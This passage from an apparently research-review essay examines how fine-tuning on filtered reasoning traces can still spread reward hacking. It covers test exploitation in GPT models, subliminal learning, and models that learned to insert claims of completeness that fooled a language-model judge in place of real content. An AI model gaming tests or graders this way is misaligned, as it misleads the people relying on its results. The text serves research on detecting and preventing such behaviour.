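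The results with other models fit this explanation. The same traces increased exploitation in GPT-4o, but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already exploited often. A model that reasons about special cases in 60% of its traces would fall towards 25%. In every model, removing the system prompt before fine-tuning led to more exploitation than keeping it.

This result calls for caution because the dataset was tiny and the researchers observed the effect only on these programming tasks and a multiple-choice version of them. Developers already use the same procedure to make a model behave as if it had a helpful prompt, so some transfer was to be expected. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on the programs alone, which would show whether the reasoning was responsible. They reported that the exploit-free traces did nearly as much harm as training entirely on exploits, but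 the exploits in that comparison kept the prompt that encouraged them. By the logic of inoculation prompting, that would have reduced their effect.

### Signals that no reader could find

Filtering traces by their content would not be enough if they could pass on a habit that doesn't appear in their text. In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference, such as for cats, generates sequences of random numbers. Even after a filter removes everything except the numbers, a student model fine-tuned on them sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

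Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4% afterwards, but only 12.9% without the system prompt used during fine-tuning.

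Subliminal learning is therefore a weak reason to distrust filtered traces in general. It probably can't explain all of the August 2025 results either. A purely subliminal signal should mainly affect the model that generated the traces, but traces from GPT-4o-mini also affected GPT-4o. Subliminal learning may still have contributed, because the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

Visible habits in good answers are a more practical concern. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a teacher's answers to science questions, then trained them with rewards from a language-model judge. The teacher had seen the judge's grading criteria, and its answers may have included claims about their own completeness alongside real content. After 600 steps, 75.2% of the trained model's responses contained such claims, often in place of the required content. When Wang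 and colleagues told the judge to ignore the claims in the flagged responses, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only 1.7% of responses contained such claims when the model had instead learned from the teacher's word-by-word feedback on its own responses.

### Why filtering worked in Countdown-Code

The success of filtering in Countdown-Code does not contradict its failure in the August 2025 experiment. In Countdown-Code, o4-mini wrote its traces under an ordinary prompt and cheated when it was stuck. Most of its reasoning about cheating was therefore probably in the exploit traces, and the filter removed that reasoning along with them. In the August 2025 experiment, the system prompt also led to such reasoning in honest traces, where a check of the final program could not detect it.

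Self-training pipelines often sample traces with one prompt and train on them with another. STaR does this when it deletes its hints before training, as does a pipeline that samples with extra instructions about passing the tests and then drops them. The simplest precaution is to train on each trace with the prompt that produced it, or to sample without the extra instructions.

If neither is possible, developers can compare how often the kept traces mention a loophole with how often the model's traces do under its ordinary prompt. A much higher rate in the kept traces would be a warning sign. Developers could then remove enough of the traces that mention a loophole to restore the usual rate, since removing all of them would also discard legitimate solutions. Alternatively, they could fine-tune on the final programs alone.
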